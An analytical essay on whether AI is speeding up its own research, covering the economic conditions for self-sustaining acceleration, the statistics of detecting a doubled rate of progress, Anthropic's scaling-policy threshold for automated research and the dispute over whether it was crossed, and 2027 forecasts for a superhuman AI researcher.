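Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when better AI would keep speeding up AI research even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Whitfill, who also studied whether labour can replace scarce chips, is one of the nine authors. Their condition uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

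s + u × v > 1

If algorithms are already 1% more efficient but the AI systems helping researchers are no better, the amount of efficiency researchers add each year rises by s%. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The strength of the feedback loop is u × v. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI becomes v% more capable, and when AI becomes 1% more capable, the amount of efficiency researchers add each year rises by u%.

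If the sum is below 1, the rate of progress falls over time unless staff or chips grow. If it is exactly 1, the rate stays constant. If it is above 1, the rate rises by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research does not guarantee such acceleration, because a company with no human researchers can still run out of easy ideas or of chips to test them.

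Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply the same logic to a company whose AI systems have replaced every researcher. They assume that AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency while experiment compute stays fixed. In the research production function, the loop then contributes λ × α, and progress accelerates only if λα/β is above 1. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort, multiplied by α, the weight on labour. If labour and chips have equal weights, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.4 would give a ratio of 0.7, so progress would slow down after automation.

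Davidson and Houlden estimate that this labour-only r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60%, but say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Where Anthropic stands on the condition

To put numbers into their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (rise in research inputs per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

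They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). To meet the condition, one more ECI point would therefore have to raise research inputs by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

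Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in a spring 2026 survey, their productivity rose by a compounded 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They add that the fourfold figure is probably too high, and that the gain per point is probably rising.

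The conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. The table keeps their other figures and uses the range of rates in the studies they list:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research inputs per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
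| 10x (Epoch AI, all software progress) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, 9% a point would be enough, but that figure treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in all research inputs. If labour has half the weight, the figure falls to about 4%, which is below the requirement in every row of the table.

METR's result does little to change this. Cotra's estimate that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold is the highest that METR's doubling seems to support. Even if all of that speed-up came in the year to October 2026, when Anthropic gained about 29 AECI points, it would amount to about 8% per point for labour and 4% for research inputs as a whole. Progress can therefore run at twice its old pace while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. These are averages, though, and each point may add more in the latest models than in earlier ones.

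A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI doubles the efficiency of one every year while the other stays the same. The efficiency of the whole run rises by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, and it can never more than double in total. They expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as the code for running finished models, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as new model designs.

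### Three paths after a doubling

If AI assistance suddenly doubled the rate of software progress, the rate would rise from 0.45 orders of magnitude a year (2.8x) to 0.9 (7.9x). How the rate changes after that depends on why it rose.

- **One-off boost.** AI assistance arrives and then stops improving. Staff and chips keep growing at their old pace, but researchers use up the easy ideas faster than before, so the rate drifts back down.
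- **Steady higher rate.** AI assistance keeps improving just fast enough to make up for harder ideas. With equal weights on labour and chips and β at 0.5, researcher uplift must be 4x at the start, 11x after one year and 32x after two.
- **Rising rate.** AI does the research, chips stay fixed, and the labour-only r is above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is λα. With p at 0.35, each doubling takes 4% less time if r is 1.2, and 11% less if r is 2.

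The table shows the rate of progress on each path as a multiple of the old rate:

| Months after the change | One-off boost | Steady higher rate | Rising rate, r = 1.2 | Rising rate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 6 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 12 | 1.4x | 2.0x | 2.3x | 3.1x |
| 18 | 1.3x | 2.0x | 2.4x | 4.4x |
| 24 | 1.2x | 2.0x | 2.6x | 7.3x |
| Efficiency gain over 24 months | 21x | 63x | 115x | 1,600x |

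On the old trend, efficiency would have grown 8x over the two years. The company ends up well ahead of that even if the boost fades, so a large total gain does not show that efficiency is still growing quickly.

At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, the loop is hard to distinguish from a steady higher rate, and it may not last long. They assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it reaches a limit, and that r falls steadily as it approaches that limit. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, or 3 to 9 doublings. The r = 1.2 column, which ignores the limit, reaches nearly 7 doublings by month 24. A loop of that strength could therefore begin and end before outsiders had enough data to recognise it.

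### How long a doubling takes to detect

Suppose a company or an industry releases eight comparable models a year, which is close to the pace at which new records have appeared on the ECI. Each model's measured efficiency misses the trend line by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The standard error of a fitted slope is:

SE = 0.3 / √(sum of squared distances from the middle date)

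For eight evenly spaced models over one year, the sum is 0.86 and the standard error is 0.32 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling adds 0.45 to the slope, which is only 1.4 standard errors. A test at the usual 5% level needs about two, so it would miss a real doubling roughly seven times in ten. More time helps a great deal, because it adds models and also spreads them out:

| Time since the break | Models | Standard error of new slope | Size of a doubling in standard errors | If the old slope is also uncertain |
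|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 months | 12 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.12 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The last column assumes that the analyst estimated the old slope from two years of similar data. The uncertainty in that estimate makes little difference after one year, when the new slope is much less certain. After two years the slopes are equally uncertain, and the evidence for a doubling is nearly a third weaker than it would be if the old slope were known exactly.

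An analyst who picks the break date after looking at the data needs still stronger evidence. Trying five dates at the 5% level can raise the chance of a false alarm to as much as 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, the analyst would need a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. After two years, a real doubling would pass that test only about half the time. Epoch AI dealt with this problem by having its software choose between a straight line and a line with a break, with a penalty for the added complexity. An analyst could avoid most of this problem by choosing the date before looking at the data, for example the month when a company gave all its researchers a new agent.

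Telling the paths apart takes longer than detecting the doubling. One way is to compare their slopes in the second year, when each has a standard error of about 0.32. The slope is about 0.59 for the one-off boost and 0.90 for the steady higher rate, a difference of about one standard error. A rising rate with r at 1.2 has a slope of 1.10, which is even closer to the steady rate's. An analyst would need about three years of data to distinguish either path from the steady rate. Only the strong loop, with r at 2, is distinguishable after two years, with a second-year slope of about 2.1.

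These figures all depend on the assumed scatter. If the scatter around the trend were half as large, the standard errors would halve, and a doubling would be clear within a year. Researchers inside a company can reduce the scatter by measuring every new method on the same tests, which is one reason METR's access to Anthropic's data mattered.

### Thresholds in use

Under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research if either its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation.

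Dramatic acceleration means that the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This comparison protects against an unusually slow baseline, which was one reason METR gave that Anthropic's acceleration might be overestimated. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computation or generally higher productivity, caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to "even greater acceleration".

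In its policy, Anthropic defines a doubling by the growth of effective compute. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x, and doubling that pace means 81x a year. If computation keeps growing 3x, efficiency has to grow 27x, three times its earlier pace. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect.

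METR used a higher threshold in its 2025 forecasting survey, three times the average pace from 2018 to 2024, sustained for two years. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 729x a year instead of 81x. The survey's threshold also doesn't consider what caused the speedup, so a burst of spending on chips could meet it.

The eight AI forecasting experts in the survey gave a median 20% chance that this would happen before 2029, and ten forecasters with strong records on general questions gave 8%. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical computation was unlikely, and that improvements made after the main training stage were the most likely to speed up. Assuming that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The sample was small, and on some questions participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

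A tripling would be easier to confirm than a doubling. With the assumed scatter, it would be 2.8 standard errors above the old trend after one year. But a company that waited for a tripling could miss a feedback loop at an earlier stage, when precautions are easier to put in place.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company revised its threshold between risk reports. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, but it did not think its research was moving twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

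METR, which had read the private version of the risk report, disputed the assessment on 5 November. One leading indicator in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97x, and METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further the next day, concluding from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic's position shifted within about a week. In a securities filing on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to a Chinese news report on the filing (Yang 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*), the company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still assessing the data. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November,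 it amended the filing again and said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model while the filing concerns the company's future research. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling.

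The disagreement was therefore partly about what to measure. METR and Cotra looked at the company's pace of progress, while the system card looked at one model's contribution. The available data could not have settled the difference between 1.97 and 2, because distinguishing those rates would take almost 14 years of models with the scatter assumed in the detection example, even if the old slope were known exactly.

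By November there was little left to dispute about the rate, but the evidence for the rest of the test is weaker. The test only requires that it be plausible to attribute the acceleration to AI. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of it easily meets that standard, although the reasons behind the guess are secret. The test also requires that the acceleration should continue. The main public support for this is METR's finding, reported by Lorica, of no obvious bottlenecks over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks too.

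A low standard of proof makes sense for a safety threshold. A company that waited for a statistically clear doubling would take precautions about two years after the change began, when its software would already be improving seven times as fast as before on the r = 2 path. But because the standard is low, Anthropic's determination is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it may appear. It records a plausible cause and an expectation, and the company could make it honestly even if a new training method turned out to explain most of the doubling.

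### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, drew the strongest conclusion from METR's result. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate combines METR's finding that the pace doubled with a guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. On that guess, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

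That puts AI's effect five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the group's model gave a below 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with its most bullish member's settings. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point where a company that could keep only its AI researchers or a team of the best human ones would choose the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

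| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
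| Davidson's simple model, if software progress sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods extend recent trends and don't include further acceleration from automation. The forecast from research taste would therefore hold up even if AI were not the main cause of the doubling, as long as the new rate continued. If the faster rate is temporary, that forecast is too early. Forecasts that extend self-reported speed-ups also carry forward any exaggeration by staff.

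The full model depends much more on METR's guesses. If AI accounts for half of a doubling instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI is 1.3x. An 80% share also gives 1.3x if the total speed-up is 1.4x, which is METR's slope ratio for all developers' models. If the total is 3x, which would not surprise METR, an 80% share gives 2.1x. The forecasters' 1.7x is in the middle of this wide range, but the February 2027 date is calculated as if 1.7x were certain.

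Filtering a model by a result to which the model gave a very low probability also calls for caution, because either the model was wrong or the measurement was too high. Suppose the model's 4% was a fair estimate, and METR's method would give a reading of 1.7x or more 90% of the time when the true value is that high and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance that the true value is that high would then be only about 16%. Lifland and colleagues clearly trust METR's result more than this, and Anthropic's own statements give them some reason to. But in that case, the February date comes from a model whose errors they are still trying to explain, using settings they had recently thought improbable.

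The group also ran the model with a speed-up from AI of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, which made the forecasts later. These two values would mean that AI's contribution is growing quickly, as a loop requires. But they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's AECI scores, which rise in a roughly straight line at about twice the old rate. If AI's factor went from 1.2 to 1.7 while the total stayed at 2, everything else must have slowed from 1.7 times the old rate to 1.2 times over the same six months. That could have happened, since METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. A simpler explanation is that the total was below 2 in the spring, as dprkay's analysis suggests, or that one of the two estimates is wrong.

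Cotra makes a similar extrapolation when she warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. On the paths above, that requires an r well above 1, because at the median r of 1.2 the rate of progress rises by less than a sixth in the first year.

### Why the size of a break cannot settle its cause

The 2024 trend break, which reasoning models probably caused, was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. An observer in 2026 who applied only the first half of Anthropic's test, a doubled rate of progress, would have had to count the 2024 break as a possible sign of automated research. The known abilities of models in 2024 rule out that explanation.

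A larger break would be stronger evidence that AI is automating its own research. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Nothing in the historical record of language models suggests that a new training method can make progress eight times as fast for years. But the speedup now in dispute is a doubling, which ordinary causes could well explain, so we would need other features of the break to tell whether AI was speeding up its own research.

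A break that lasts long enough rules out some explanations. A one-off jump in level stops affecting the slope once enough later models are available, and if AI gives a boost but never improves, the rate of progress falls to 1.2 times the old rate after two years. However, a new training method can keep the rate high for as long as AI assistance can, though the gains from such methods eventually run out. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. A period of fast progress at Anthropic that began in October 2025 could end the same way.

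**A rising rate** of progress is the most distinctive sign of a strong loop and would be good evidence that the loop is self-sustaining. However, faster growth in the size of training runs can also raise the rate, since the advantage of some methods grows with scale. A steady rate leaves open whether AI is doing most of the work or almost none. On the steady path in the table, researcher uplift grows from 4x to 32x in two years, but the rate stays the same because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offsets the whole increase.

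The measure of inputs has to include more than the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computation for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that experiments took the rest. If Anthropic's split is similar, METR's finding that training computation did not grow faster covers only a small part of the company's chips. AI labour also uses chips. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A company that gives its agents more chips will get more AI labour even if its models don't improve, and only the increase that comes from better models belongs to the loop in the condition.

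Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this feedback loop "self-evidently already occurring" at individual companies. It could accelerate progress even if humans still did all the research, so a company would need to subtract the effect of the chips it bought with its growing revenue before attributing a speedup to automation.

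Breaks at several companies are useful evidence that AI is automating research if they occur as capable agents spread and are smaller at companies that use the agents less. If each break instead follows a company's adoption of a training technique, as in nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later, that suggests the technique caused it. The two patterns will overlap when a technique and a strong agent arrive together. An effect at only one company could also come from a better internal model that its rivals lack.

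**Gains at a fixed scale** test the mechanism most directly, because a self-sustaining software loop has to work without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability can't rise until the company gets more chips, however good its automated researchers are. Real methods are less extreme, but at the small-scale rate of 1.5x a year in the table of conditions, each ECI point would have to raise research inputs by 42%, far more than even the most optimistic survey of Anthropic's staff implies.

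Their appendix also suggests that researchers may have found mostly scale-dependent methods because they expected to have ever more chips and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look, and might find methods that past experience gives no sign of, which would make a fast loop more plausible. Efficiency estimates at several scales, before and after a company adopts stronger agents, would show whether this is happening. Cunningham and colleagues list such estimates among the data that AI companies could feasibly publish.
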